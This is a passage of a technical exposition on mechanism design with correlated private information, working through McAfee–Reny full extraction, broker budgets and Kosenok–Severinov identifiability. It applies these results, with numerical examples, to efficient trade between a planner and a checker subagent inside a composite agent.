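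Let $\pi(t)$ be the rent that type $t$ expects from the trading procedure before fees. McAfee and Reny proved that no type's density is an average of other types' densities if and only if, for every continuous rent function $\pi$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a finite menu with $0 \le \pi(t) - y(t) < \varepsilon$ for all types. The left-hand inequality keeps participation voluntary. The condition on densities is the Crémer–McLean condition, except that the averages may run over infinitely many types.

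The condition holds, for example, if every type has some outcome $s$ that it considers more likely than any other type does. A prize for that outcome is then worth more to that type than to any other. The family $f(s \mid t) = t s^{t-1}$, in which higher types expect higher reports, also satisfies the condition, and its fee schedules can be quadratic in $s$.

Standard methods for eliciting beliefs, such as quadratic scoring rules, cannot replace a menu because they give the designer too little control over what each type pays on average. *Elicitability* (2025) gives this as the reason Crémer and McLean did not use them.

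### How the proof works

The proof of the "only if" half is the same as in the finite case. Here, the density of some type $t_0$ is an average of other types' densities, and each type $t$ has a rent of $(t - t_0)^2$.

The other half has three steps.

1. Consider all the expected-fee curves $y(t)$ that a designer can produce. The designer can add two of them, multiply one by a positive number, raise or lower one by a constant, and take the lower envelope of several by putting all their schedules on one menu.
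2. Suppose that for every type $t_0$ the designer can produce a U-shaped curve, nearly zero at $t_0$ and at least 1 for all types more than a small distance away. Stretching this curve upwards and adding $\pi(t_0)$ gives a curve that is close to the rent at $t_0$ and above it for distant types. The lower envelope of enough such curves follows the whole rent function, and a small discount keeps it from exceeding the rent anywhere.
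3. If there were no U-shaped curve at some $t_0$, a hyperplane would separate the fee curves from the U-shaped ones. Such a hyperplane amounts to two averages over separate sets of types that produce the same density. By the condition, neither average can consist of $t_0$ alone, so each puts some weight on types away from $t_0$. A U-shaped curve that is tall enough at the right types then falls on the wrong side of the hyperplane, which is a contradiction.

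The second step resembles the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a standard result on approximating continuous functions. One version of that theorem uses both minima and maxima, but a party choosing its own fee produces only a minimum. McAfee and Reny needed a version with minima alone, which they published separately as *A Stone-Weierstrass Theorem without closure under suprema* (1992).

The $\varepsilon$ is needed because Lopomo and colleagues constructed beliefs that satisfy the condition but make full extraction impossible, even with an infinite menu. In their example, any bet that is fair for type 0 and favourable to no type is also fair for type 1. If type 1 has the larger rent, it can take type 0's schedule and keep the difference. A designer can reduce this difference to almost nothing by adding a bet that separates the two types and leaving a little surplus to types near 0.

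They also point out that some types may not choose the schedule meant for them, even when the menu removes nearly all rents. This is harmless here because the choice of schedule doesn't affect the trade that follows.

### A correlated distribution that fails

McAfee and Reny give an example of a correlated distribution that fails the condition:

$$f(s \mid t) = 1 + (2s-1)\,t.$$

Let $t$ be the buyer's value and $s$ the seller's cost. A buyer with value 0 thinks every cost is equally likely and expects a cost of 1/2, while a buyer with value 1 expects 2/3. The distribution is also *affiliated*, meaning a higher value makes higher costs relatively more likely throughout the range. Auction theorists often assume affiliation, which is a strong form of positive dependence.

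The average cost of a schedule $z$ to type $t$ is

$$\int_0^1 z(s)\,ds + t \int_0^1 (2s-1)\,z(s)\,ds,$$

which is a straight line in $t$. The lower envelope of straight lines is concave, so no menu can produce a U-shaped curve. The designer cannot charge types 0 and 1 more than type 0.5 on average, because type 0.5's beliefs are exactly halfway between theirs.

The density can also be written as $(1-t)\cdot 1 + t \cdot 2s$, as though the cost came from one of two distributions and $t$ were the probability of the second. The condition fails in the same way whenever two parties are linked only by a hidden cause with two possible states. For example, if the shared problem is either easy or hard, and the planner's and checker's circumstances are otherwise independent, the planner's beliefs about the checker depend only on the probability it assigns to the problem being hard. All its possible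 beliefs lie on a line segment, so every type between the two extremes fails the condition, however strong the correlation.

### The broker's accounts

To apply the theorem to trade, McAfee and Reny start with a procedure that is efficient but far too generous to both parties. The seller gives the buyer the slot whenever the reported value is at least the reported cost. The buyer pays the seller's reported cost, and the seller receives the buyer's reported value. Neither party's report affects its own price, so reporting honestly is a dominant strategy. Each party gains the full $v - c$ from a trade, where $v$ is the value and $c$ the cost.

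The broker collects $c$ and pays out $v$, so it loses $v - c$ on every trade. On average it loses $G$, the expected gains from efficient trade. Each party's rent also averages $G$.

The broker then sells each party the right to take part. If the beliefs of both parties satisfy the condition, fee menus recover at least $G - \varepsilon$ from each, and the broker ends up with at least

$$(G-\varepsilon) + (G-\varepsilon) - G = G - 2\varepsilon.$$

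It can return this money as lump sums, divided between the parties in any proportion. The lump sums do not depend on anyone's report, so they leave incentives unchanged. Trade is then efficient and voluntary for every type, and the budget balances on average.

In the running example, $G$ is 1.375 at $q = 0.75$. Under the generous procedure, a buyer with value 1 expects a rent of 0.75 and a buyer with value 5 expects 2. A single fee schedule recovers both rents by charging the buyer 0.125 if the seller's cost is low and 2.625 if it is high. The seller pays 0.125 if the buyer's value is high and 2.625 if it is low.

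| Seller's cost | Buyer's value | Probability | Broker's loss on the trade | Buyer's fee | Seller's fee | Broker's balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.375 | 1 | 0.125 | 2.625 | +1.75 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.125 | 5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | −4.75 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.375 | 1 | 2.625 | 0.125 | +1.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.125 | 0 | 2.625 | 2.625 | +5.25 |

The broker's balance averages 1.375. If the broker returns 0.6875 to each party, every type expects a gain of 0.6875 and the broker breaks even on average. But when the cost is 0 and the value is 5, the broker is then short by 6.125, compared with 3 under the simple prices in the first table. The shortfall is larger because the generous procedure creates larger rents, which take larger bets to recover.

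*The Fiscal Limits of Efficient Trade* (Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla, 2026) studies independent types, for which the average deficit is unavoidable but the designer can control how it varies. With cost and value uniform between 0 and 1, the broker can lose as much as 1 in a single meeting under the generous procedure. Le and colleagues construct a mechanism that keeps honesty a dominant strategy and limits the broker's loss to 1/4. If honesty only has to be an equilibrium, the designer can spread the deficit evenly, so that the broker loses 1/6 every time. Correlation lets a broker eliminate the average loss, but in the running example it makes the worst-case loss much larger.

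### Efficient trade needs less than full extraction

The broker pays out $2G$ in rents but needs only half of that back to break even, so trade can be efficient even if the theorem's condition fails. The density $1 + (2s-1)t$ shows how much room there is. (The figures for this case are new calculations, not McAfee and Reny's.) Let the buyer's value be uniform between 0 and 1. Under the generous procedure, a buyer with value $t$ expects

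$$\pi(t) = \int_0^t (t-s)\bigl(1+(2s-1)t\bigr)\,ds = \frac{t^2}{2} - \frac{t^3}{2} + \frac{t^4}{3}.$$

This curve is convex, but fee menus can only produce concave ones. The broker does best with a straight line that touches the curve at $t = 0.5$. It collects 1/12 on average, about 77 percent of the buyer's average rent of 13/120. A similar calculation for the seller gives about 97 percent. After covering the loss of $G$ on the trades, the broker has about three quarters of $G$ left.

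Flat fees would have recovered nothing, because a buyer with value 0 and a seller with cost 1 have no rent to pay them from. The bets are therefore enough to pay for efficient trade, with a good deal left over, even though the distribution fails the McAfee–Reny condition. Two subagents who only want to trade efficiently may not need the condition to hold.

### Making the bet depend on the trade

McAfee and Reny also found a mechanism with an explicit formula. The seller receives the buyer's reported value if they trade and nothing otherwise, so the seller reports its cost honestly and keeps all the gains from trade. The buyer pays its own report $r$, adjusted by a bet on whether the trade happens. *Optimality versus Practicality in Market Design* (Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis, 2013) gives the derivation, which is simpler if the two adjustments to the buyer's payment are treated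 as a single bet.

Write $F(r \mid v)$ for the probability, according to a buyer with value $v$, that the seller's cost is at most $r$. This is the probability that a report of $r$ leads to a trade. Let $F_2$ be the rate at which it changes as $v$ rises with $r$ held fixed. The bet has a total stake $B(r)$. The buyer gets a discount of $(1 - F(r \mid r))\,B(r)$ if there is a trade, and pays $F(r \mid r)\,B(r)$ if there is none. For an honest buyer the bet averages zero, so its expected gain from the whole mechanism is also zero. A buyer whose true value is $v$ but who reports $r$ expects

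$$u(v,r) = (v-r)\,F(r \mid v) + B(r)\bigl[F(r \mid v) - F(r \mid r)\bigr].$$

The first term is the gain from understating the value, and the second is the loss on the bet. If buyers with higher values expect higher costs, a buyer who understates its value thinks a trade less likely than an honest buyer with value $r$ would, so it loses on the bet. To stop types just above and just below $r$ from gaining, the slope of $u$ in $v$ must be zero at $v = r$. This determines the stake:

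$$F(r \mid r) + B(r)\,F_2(r \mid r) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad B(r) = -\frac{F(r \mid r)}{F_2(r \mid r)}.$$

The buyer therefore pays $-F^2/F_2$ if there is no trade and gets a discount of $-F(1-F)/F_2$ if there is, with both amounts evaluated at the buyer's own report.

A zero slope only rules out gains from small lies. McAfee and Reny's two conditions rule out large ones as well:

$$F_2(r \mid v) < 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial v}\left[\,v + \frac{F(r \mid v)}{F_2(r \mid v)}\right] \ge 0.$$

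The first condition, *first-order stochastic dominance*, requires buyers with higher values to put less probability on the cost being below any given level. The second, a *hazard-rate* condition, limits how abruptly these beliefs can level off as $v$ rises. Under both conditions, $u(v,r)$ rises until $v = r$ and falls afterwards, so no type gets more than zero by reporting $r$.

Rearranging $u(v,r) \le 0$ gives a more intuitive version of the second condition:

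$$\frac{1}{F(r \mid v)} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{F(r \mid r)} + \frac{v-r}{B(r)\,F(r \mid r)}.$$

The right-hand side is the tangent to the curve $1/F(r \mid v)$ at $v = r$. Lying is never profitable if this curve stays above its tangents, so the hazard-rate condition is equivalent to $1/F(r \mid v)$ being convex in $v$.

The density $1 + (2s-1)t$ passes this test because $F(r \mid v)$ decreases linearly in $v$, so its reciprocal is convex. The closed form therefore extracts the buyer's full rent under this distribution, which no fee menu could do. A buyer who reports 0.5 trades with probability 0.375, receives a discount of 0.9375 if trade occurs, and pays 0.5625 otherwise. A buyer with value 0 or 1 who made the same report would lose 0.0625 on average.

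The difference is what a party can do after choosing a bet. With a fee menu, a buyer with value 1 can take the schedule meant for value 0.5 and then trade as usual, even when the cost is 0.9. In the closed-form mechanism, the buyer can take that bet only by reporting 0.5, and so loses every trade with a cost above 0.5. McAfee pointed out in 2007 that this mechanism allows efficient trade in cases where participation charges that don't depend on a sale would not.

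An honest buyer's payments have the same mean as the seller's receipts, so the budget balances on average, though not in every outcome. The mechanism requires the buyer to know the distribution of costs, but the seller can report honestly without knowing anything about the buyer.

### A common level plus noise

Suppose both tasks share a common level of difficulty, and each subagent's amount is that level plus independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Satterthwaite and colleagues study this kind of model, with the common level equally likely to be anywhere on the number line. A buyer with value $v$ then believes the seller's cost is normally distributed with mean $v$ and variance $2\sigma^2$. The paper's tables cover markets with two to sixteen traders on each side. The figures for one buyer and one seller come from applying the same formulas to that case.

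An honest buyer expects to trade half the time, so $F = 1/2$, and $F_2 = -1/(2\sqrt{\pi}\,\sigma)$. The payment and the discount are therefore the same size:

$$\frac{F^2}{-F_2} = \frac{F(1-F)}{-F_2} = \frac{\sqrt{\pi}}{2}\,\sigma \approx 0.886\,\sigma.$$

The difference between value and cost has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, so the expected gains from trade are $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 0.564\,\sigma$. At every meeting, the buyer wins or loses $\pi/2$ times this amount, or about $0.886\,\sigma$. Since the seller receives exactly what the buyer reported, the broker takes the other side of the bet, losing $0.886\,\sigma$ when there is a trade and gaining $0.886\,\sigma$ when there isn't. It is difficult to do without the broker when there are only two parties, because, as *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) notes, the two conditions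 that usually make this possible cannot both hold in that case.

In a simpler procedure, the buyer makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. The best offer in this model is about 1.06σ below the buyer's value, and it secures about 75 percent of the possible gains. The closed form secures the rest, about 0.139σ per meeting, but exposes the buyer to a loss of 0.886σ half the time.

Satterthwaite and colleagues compared the two approaches in larger markets, using a double auction that reduces to this single offer when there is one trader on each side. The auction loses 7.9 percent of the gains with two traders on each side and less than 0.3 percent with eight. They conclude that exploiting the correlation is a complicated way to achieve a modest improvement. Their conclusion is convincing for markets of that size, but with only two subagents, the single offer loses about a quarter of the gains.

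### Normal values with any positive correlation

If the common level could be anywhere, the parties' values are almost perfectly correlated. To allow weaker correlation, let value and cost be jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A buyer with value $v$ then believes that the cost is normal with mean $\rho v$ and variance $1 - \rho^2$. These beliefs satisfy the McAfee–Reny condition for every $\rho$ except zero, because averaging normal distributions with the same variance but different means produces a distribution with a larger variance.

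For the closed form, write $x = (r - \rho v)/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, and let $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ be the standard normal distribution function and density. The derivative in the hazard-rate condition works out as

$$2 + \frac{x\,\Phi(x)}{\varphi(x)},$$

which is greater than 1 for every $x$. So the closed form works for every positive correlation, however weak. It is easy to reach a stricter conclusion by mistake. If the report moves together with the value in the derivative, the expression is negative for high values and, when $\rho$ is below one half, at the median too. But the incentive condition compares different true values for the same report, so the report has to stay fixed.

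With a negative correlation, the closed form fails for every report, because buyers with higher values expect lower costs and the bet rewards lying. Fee menus can still work, since the McAfee–Reny condition does not depend on the direction of the correlation. A negative correlation could matter for two subagents if, for example, careful planning makes the checker's job easier.

A positive link isn't always enough either. Suppose the shared problem is easy or hard, and each party's amount is normally distributed, with a higher mean for hard problems and the same spread in both cases. A buyer with a high enough value is almost certain that the problem is hard, and a still higher value barely changes its beliefs. The curve $1/F(r \mid v)$ levels off there and is no longer convex, so a buyer with a very high value can gain by lying.

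Even where the formula works, the payments vary greatly. At $\rho = 0.5$, a buyer with an average value pays about 1.1 when there is no trade, compared with expected gains from trade of 0.4. A buyer whose value is two standard deviations above average pays about 6.5. At $\rho = 0.1$, these payments rise to about 6.2 and 119, while the expected gains are only 0.54.

### Whether private information is "often worthless"

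McAfee and Reny described information rents, and the inefficiency that designers accept to reduce them, as "an artifact of the presumption that information is independently distributed". They concluded that private information is often worthless to whoever holds it. They thought that correlated information was natural in many economic problems, and that it eliminated the inefficiencies economists usually attribute to private information.

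The buyer's knowledge of its own value is worthless only as bargaining power. The slot still cannot go to the right party without it, but the buyer can no longer use it to claim a share of the gains. The lump sums in the broker's mechanism determine the shares, and whoever sets them can give all the gains to the buyer, all to the seller, or half to each. This might be an advantage for a composite agent, since its designer could choose the division without losing any trades.

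The claim also implies a strange discontinuity. *Mechanism Design with Private Communication* points out that the trade-off between efficiency and rents disappears as soon as types are even slightly correlated. In the running example, moving from $q = 0.5$ to $q = 0.501$ turns the broker's average loss of 0.25 into a profit of nearly 1.75, a change larger than the total gains from trade. To collect that profit using the prices in the first table, the broker needs a buyer who values the slot at 1 to accept a bet, winning about 498 or losing about 500, for the right to buy it.

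## Balancing the budget when only the two subagents can pay

Both theorems assume a broker who takes the other side of every bet, because the bets cancel on average but not in each meeting. If a composite agent consists of only two subagents, one receives whatever the other pays, and correlation becomes far less useful.

### Why the seller cannot take the buyer's bet

Letting the seller replace the broker doesn't work. *Individually rational, budget-balanced mechanisms and allocation of surplus* (Kosenok and Severinov, 2008) explains that whoever receives a party's fines has a reason to misreport its own type so that the other party's honest report looks like a lie.

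In the running example at $q = 0.75$, suppose the broker's prices stay as in the first table but the seller becomes the counterparty to the buyer's bet. A seller with cost 0 believes that the buyer's value is 1 with probability 0.75. It pays such a buyer 0.5 if it reports its cost honestly, but collects 1.5 if it claims a cost of 4. The false claim raises its expected income from the bet by 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. It loses nothing in the trade, because under the broker's prices this seller expects the same income from either report.

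No cleverer bet avoids the problem. (The following argument is a new derivation, not Kosenok and Severinov's.) Let $b(v,c)$ be what the buyer receives from the seller when they report $v$ and $c$. Suppose that $b$ averages zero for every honest type of both parties, and that no type can profit from it by lying. Now let the buyer ignore its true value and report at random, choosing each value as often as honest buyers report it. Its average receipt is

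$$\sum_{v}\sum_{c} P(v)\,P(c)\,b(v,c).$$

If the seller reports at random instead, while the buyer is honest, the pairs of reports have the same distribution, so the seller's average receipt is minus this sum. Neither party may profit from lying, so the sum must be zero. A random report is a mixture of honest reports and lies. Since the mixture averages zero and none of the lies makes a profit, every lie must average zero too. So if honest types break even on average in a bet between two parties, and no lie makes an average profit, then no lie makes an average loss either, however strongly the parties' types are correlated.

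### What could act as the broker inside an agent

A central allocator is the most natural candidate to balance the budget. If it issues the credits that subagents spend, it can create credits to cover a deficit and destroy any surplus. The credits keep their value as long as deficits and surpluses roughly cancel over time.

A shared reserve can also serve as the third party, provided that its gains and losses don't flow back to the two traders. Suppose that after every meeting they split the reserve's surplus or make up its deficit equally. Their net payments then sum to zero, so the reserve is no longer a third party. The traders can therefore receive money from it only in amounts fixed before they report, like the lump sums in McAfee and Reny's mechanism.

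A third subagent with no relevant private information could take the bets for a small fee. The payments among the three would then sum to zero in every outcome, but the third subagent would effectively be a broker and would have to absorb the same large gains and losses. The two traders could also collude against any of these brokers.

Kosenok and Severinov give a practical reason for doing without a broker. If payments balance in every outcome, a designer can write the rules and then leave. Their examples are constitutions, laws and codes of behaviour written by earlier generations. The developer of a composite agent may be in the same position, if they set the terms on which its subagents bargain but take no part in the bargaining.

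### The Identifiability condition

Kosenok and Severinov consider any number of agents, each with finitely many types, who share a common prior $p$ and value money linearly. Each agent's payoff may depend on the others' types as well as its own. If every agent is honest, the reports follow $p$. If the reports follow some other distribution $g$, the resulting fines should go to an agent that could not have produced $g$ by lying.

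If agent $i$ reports type $t$ when its true type is sometimes $s$, the others' honest reports follow a weighted average of $i$'s belief rows $p_{-i}(\cdot \mid s)$. Such averages are all that $i$ can bring about by lying alone. The prior satisfies *Identifiability* if, for every $g \neq p$, some agent $i$ makes some report $t$ with positive probability under $g$ such that

$$g_{-i}(\cdot \mid t) \;\neq\; \sum_{s} c_s\, p_{-i}(\cdot \mid s) \qquad \text{for all weights } c_s \ge 0.$$

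Whenever the pattern of reports $g$ differs from the honest one, at least one agent makes a report that its own lying cannot explain. Kosenok and Severinov call that agent's reported type a nondeviator. An agent that reports this type can safely receive the fines, because it cannot produce $g$ by itself.

Their theorem adds the Crémer–McLean condition, which makes every lie statistically detectable from the agents' reports. If the prior satisfies Identifiability and the Crémer–McLean condition holds for every agent, then any decision rule whose expected total gain is not negative has a mechanism that is incentive compatible, voluntary and balanced in every outcome. The designer can also divide the expected gains among the agents' types in any way that leaves no type with a loss. If either condition fails, then for some payoffs no such mechanism is efficient.

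The proof builds the payments in three layers:

1. The fines balance in every outcome, average zero for every honest type and cost every liar something on average. Kosenok and Severinov show that such fines exist exactly when both conditions hold. They find them by representing each lie as a vector and measuring the distance from the hull of these vectors to the space spanned by the requirements of balance and fairness. If the two sets don't touch, the line between their nearest points gives the fines.
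2. A second set of balanced payments gives each type the share of the gains that the designer has chosen for it.
3. The designer multiplies the fines until they outweigh anything a type could gain by lying, either from the decision or from the second set of payments.

Kosenok and Severinov state that with two agents only independent priors are identifiable, and describe the proof as straightforward but tedious. The random-report argument gives a short proof. Let $g$ be the distribution in which each party's reports have their usual frequencies but are independent of the other's. Either party can produce $g$ alone by reporting at random, so neither can be a nondeviator. If the types are correlated, $g$ differs from $p$ and Identifiability fails. If they are independent, the Crémer–McLean condition fails, so two parties can never satisfy both conditions.

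Two correlated parties may still be able to trade efficiently by themselves. Kosenok and Severinov prove that the conditions are necessary by constructing payoffs under which one type gains a great deal by imitating another while the group has little surplus to spend on rents. Two particular subagents may have more favourable payoffs, so we have to check their actual costs and values.

### The running example without a broker

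Economists have long studied this two-party problem. Matsuo (1989), in *On incentive compatible, individually rational, and ex post efficient mechanisms for bilateral trading*, studied it soon after Myerson and Satterthwaite, and Gresik (1991), in *Efficient bilateral trade with statistically dependent beliefs*, addressed the correlated case. Kunimoto and Zhang (2026), in *Locally robust implementation of efficient bilateral trade with correlated beliefs*, identified an "ex ante welfare" condition that any efficient two-party mechanism must meet when there are finitely many types, even if each party's value depends on what the other knows. With only two types per party, one can work out the answer directly. The calculations in the rest of this subsection are new.

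The cost is 0 or 4, and the value is 1 or 5. Every payment goes from buyer to seller and may be negative. Let the payment be $x$ when the cost and value are both low, $y$ when the cost is 0 and the value is 5, $z$ when both are high, and $n$ when there is no trade. Efficiency determines when the parties trade, so we only need to choose the four payments.

A buyer with value 5 believes that the cost is 4 with probability $q$. It reports honestly if

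$$(1-q)(5-y) + q(5-z) \;\ge\; (1-q)(5-x) - q\,n.$$

A seller with cost 0 believes that the value is 1 with probability $q$. It reports honestly if

$$q\,x + (1-q)\,y \;\ge\; q\,n + (1-q)\,z.$$

Adding the two inequalities eliminates both $y$ and $n$:

$$5 - qz + qx \;\ge\; 5(1-q) + (1-q)(z-x), \qquad \text{so} \qquad z - x \le 5q.$$

The price when both levels are high can therefore exceed the price when both are low by at most $5q$. The payment $n$ does not affect this limit, because charging the buyer when there is no trade deters buyers from understating their value but gives sellers an equally strong incentive to overstate their cost.

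Participation pushes the two prices apart. A buyer with value 1 and a seller with cost 4 take part only if

$$q(1-x) - (1-q)\,n \ge 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad q(z-4) + (1-q)\,n \ge 0.$$

Adding these eliminates $n$ again and leaves $q(z - x - 3) \ge 0$, so the gap $z - x$ must be at least 3 for any positive $q$. Both requirements can hold only if $5q \ge 3$, that is, $q \ge 0.6$.

Prices of 1, 2.5 and 4, with no payment when there is no trade, achieve efficiency whenever $q \ge 0.6$. A buyer with value 5 expects to gain $2.5(1-q) + q$ if it is honest and $4(1-q)$ if it claims a value of 1, so honesty is at least as good when $q \ge 0.6$. The same calculation applies to a seller with cost 0. A low-value buyer who claimed a high value would pay 2.5 or 4 for something worth 1 to it, and a high-cost seller who claimed a low cost would sell for 1 or 2.5, so neither gains by lying. No honest type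 loses money in any meeting.

| | Cost 0, value 1 | Cost 0, value 5 | Cost 4, value 5 | Cost 4, value 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment from buyer to seller | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Buyer's gain | 0 | 2.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Seller's gain | 1 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

The threshold of 0.6 is also the point at which a broker using the simple prices in the first table starts to break even without bets. The two thresholds match because bets between the two parties don't help here, so correlation helps only by making a cost of 0 and a value of 5 less likely to occur together. Below 0.6, efficient trade without a subsidy needs bets with a broker, and at $q = 0.5$ even those fail. The only exception is $q = 0$, where a fixed price of 2.5 works because each party knows the other's level exactly and the only possible trade is between a cost of 0 and a value of 5.

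The threshold depends on the values. If the low value is $l$, the high value is $h$, the low cost is still 0 and the high cost is $h - l$, the same steps give a threshold of $1 - 2l/h$. With values of 0.25 and 4.25 and the same two costs, $q$ must be at least 0.88. Trades with small gains raise the threshold because they provide little money to pay the rents created by trades with large gains.

Above the threshold, the parties have some freedom in dividing the gains. At $q = 0.75$, they can set the middle price anywhere from 1 to 4. At a price of 1 the seller gets 0.5 of the 1.375 in expected gains, and at 4 it gets 0.875. At $q = 0.6$, the price must be 2.5. *Dependence in Private Values and Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (Kosmopoulou, 2001) notes more generally that one trader cannot take the whole surplus if neither may ever lose from taking part. If the parties accept losses in some meetings,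 they can shift more of the gains. At $q = 0.75$, either party's average share can then fall as low as 0.125, whereas a broker could reduce it to zero.

Below the threshold, the two parties lose little by trading without a broker. As in the independent case, they can trade with some probability below one when both levels are low or both are high. The highest common probability that keeps them honest is $2.5(1-q)/(4-5q)$. At $q = 0.55$ this is 0.9, and they lose 0.055 out of possible gains of 1.675, or about 3 percent. The loss is at most about 5.4 percent for any $q$. A composite agent with these costs and values would have little reason to set up a broker and run large bets to recover it.

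If the designer can compel participation, a fixed price of 2.5, applied whenever the reported value exceeds the reported cost, is efficient, balanced and incentive compatible at every $q$. A buyer with value 1 reports honestly, even though it then buys at a loss whenever the cost is 0, because claiming a value of 5 would make it buy at a loss every time. The rule violates only voluntary participation, and both parties would accept it before learning their types, since each gains $1.25 - 0.75q$ on average.

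### When both parties know they should agree

*Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, by Eric van Damme and Xu Lang, studies a related problem. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's setting, the slot should sometimes stay with the seller, and the difficulty is finding out when. Van Damme and Lang assume that both parties know they would both do better by agreeing, whatever their types. What each would get from any agreement is common knowledge, but each party privately knows how well it would do without one.

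Efficient agreement is then easy if every combination of types is possible, because the parties can always settle on a fixed deal that every type accepts. It remains an open question whether the terms can depend on what each party would get without a deal. Standard bargaining advice assumes they do, since a party with a better alternative should be able to hold out for more.

Van Damme and Lang prove that in an efficient mechanism each party's expected payoff must be the same for all of its types, if every combination of types is possible and the Pareto frontier is linear. The Pareto frontier is the set of payoff pairs at which neither party can gain without the other losing. It is linear when, for instance, the parties can transfer as much money as they like. The result holds even under strong negative correlation, which Van Damme and Lang had expected to be an exception. A party's claim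 to have a good alternative is more believable in that case, because the other party probably knows that its own alternative is poor.

Their proof treats the mechanism as a game in which a party's moves are the types it could report:

1. Because the mechanism is efficient and the frontier is linear, the two payoffs always have the same sum. One party's gain is the other's loss.
2. Every such game has a value, an average payoff that each party can guarantee itself whatever the other does.
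3. When both are honest, no type can expect less than this value, because it could switch to the strategy that guarantees it.
4. If some type expected more, the party would average more than its value and the other would average less. The other party would not accept that, so every type expects exactly the value.

More usable correlation makes the mechanism more rigid. If each party's belief rows are linearly independent, the payoffs must be the same in every outcome, not just on average. For example, suppose the costs are still 0 and 4 but the values are 5 and 9, so trade is always worthwhile. If $q$ is strictly between 0 and 1 but not 0.5, the only efficient and voluntary mechanism is a fixed price between 4 and 5.

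So one subagent cannot use correlation to take the whole surplus from the other. A party that knows its own type and also writes the rules is an *informed principal*. Van Damme and Lang note that, according to a 2008 paper by Severinov, an informed principal can almost always take the whole surplus when at least three parties have correlated types. With two parties, it cannot do this if all type pairs are possible and the other party has more than one type. The same problem affects equal division. If the two subagents must gain equally relative to disagreement, their payoffs have to vary with their private alternatives, so they must sometimes fail to agree.

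The assumptions do not cover every case. If some type pairs never occur, the mechanism can prescribe disagreement for reports of those pairs without losing efficiency, because honest parties never make them. Tight budgets also matter because they put a bend in the frontier. Suppose the buyer values the good at 1, the seller has no money, and the buyer assigns some seller type a probability of only 0.1. Van Damme and Lang's result then guarantees fixed terms only if the buyer's budget exceeds 10. In their example with three types per party and budgets of 1 and 0, the terms of an efficient mechanism do depend on the parties' types. With a bent frontier and no money, however, the terms still cannot depend on types if either party has only two.

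The terms can also vary if the parties accept a small chance of disagreement. Van Damme and Lang find this unattractive, because parties who know they have failed to reach a good deal will want to renegotiate. This objection is weaker for a composite agent that can commit its subagents to the outcome. Such an agent might well accept occasional disagreement so that its subagents' alternatives can affect the terms.

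### What a third subagent adds

With only the planner's and checker's reports, a designer can detect that they disagree too often but cannot tell which subagent is lying. A third subagent with its own private information can reveal which one it is. Suppose the assistant also has a memory part, whose load is low or high, and that the planner reports high while the checker reports low. If the planner is lying, both true levels are low, so the memory part's load is probably low too. If the checker is lying, both true levels are high, so the memory part's load is probably high.

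Kosenok and Severinov give an example that suits this case. Three agents have two possible types each. All three types match with a higher probability than under independence, and the remaining combinations are equally likely. When two agents report the same type and the third reports the other, the third pays each of them the same amount. When all three reports agree, nobody pays. The payments balance in every outcome, and an agent of either type who reports honestly breaks even on average.

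These fines, added to prices of 1, 2.5 and 4, make trade efficient below the threshold of 0.6. (The application to the running example is a new calculation.) Suppose any two of the three subagents match with probability 0.55. A planner with value 5 gains 0.125 by claiming a value of 1, and a checker with cost 0 gains the same amount by claiming a cost of 4.

| Levels of the other two subagents | Probability, for a planner with value 5 | Fine or receipt if honest | Fine or receipt if it claims 1 |
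|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 0.325 | 0 | −1.25 |
| One high, one low | 0.45 | +0.625 | +0.625 |
| Both low | 0.225 | −1.25 | 0 |
| Average | | 0 | −0.125 |

The average fine for lying exactly cancels the gain from lying, and the same calculation applies to the checker. The memory part has no stake in the slot. It expects to break even if it is honest and to lose 0.125 if it lies. All three are willing to take part, trade is efficient, and no money comes from outside. The scheme works for every match probability above one half, but the fines grow without limit as that probability approaches one half.

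Kosenok and Severinov prove that Identifiability holds for almost all priors when there are at least three agents, except when there are exactly three with two types each. Even then, a prior drawn uniformly at random satisfies it with probability 87.5 percent. The Crémer–McLean condition is about as easy to meet, as long as no agent has too many types. Van Damme and Lang also show that their result can fail with three parties, by constructing an example in which an efficient mechanism responds to private alternatives.

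The third subagent needs private information that is correlated with the two traders' information in a way that distinguishes one trader's lies from the other's, but it doesn't need to know either trader's cost or value. It must not side with either trader, and it must report honestly, which it has a reason to do only if the fines apply to it as well. Without such information, it can still help as a broker, but then it alone takes the other side of the traders' bets. The designer has to know the joint distribution of all three subagents' types. If each subagent has three possible types, that means 27 probabilities, compared with 9 for two subagents.

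## How large the payments are and what a subagent can afford to lose

The bets grow without limit as the correlation between the subagents' private information approaches zero, no matter who takes the other side. At some point, a subagent that loses can't or won't pay.

### The bets in the running example

The calculations in this subsection are new. Under the broker's simple prices, a buyer with value 5 has a rent of $4(1-q)$. To charge this buyer the full 5, the broker must make a false claim of 1 cost it at least that much. The bet attached to a report of 1 pays the buyer $(1-q)S$ if the seller's cost is 0 and charges it $qS$ if the cost is 4, where $S$ is the scale of the bet. A buyer whose value really is 1 breaks even at any scale. A buyer with value 5 loses $(2q-1)S$ on average, so the bet removes its whole rent when

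$$S = \frac{4(1-q)}{2q-1}.$$

The low-value buyer then pays $qS$ whenever the seller's cost is high, which is when they don't trade. A seller with cost 4 pays the same amount when the buyer's value is low, so both lose in the same meetings.

Two subagents who only want to trade efficiently need much less. With the simple prices and no bets, the broker loses $1.5 - 2.5q$ on average. If both parties face bets of scale $S$, the broker can take an extra $(2q-1)S$ from a high-value buyer or a low-cost seller without tempting either to lie. Each of these types turns up half the time, so the extra income also averages $(2q-1)S$ per meeting. The broker breaks even when

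$$S = \frac{1.5-2.5q}{2q-1},$$

and needs no bets once $q$ reaches 0.6, the same threshold as for two parties trading without a broker.

| Match probability $q$ | Expected gains from trade | Low-value buyer's loss under full extraction | Low-value buyer's loss if the broker only breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 1.735 | 50 | 5.7 |
| 0.55 | 1.675 | 9.9 | 0.69 |
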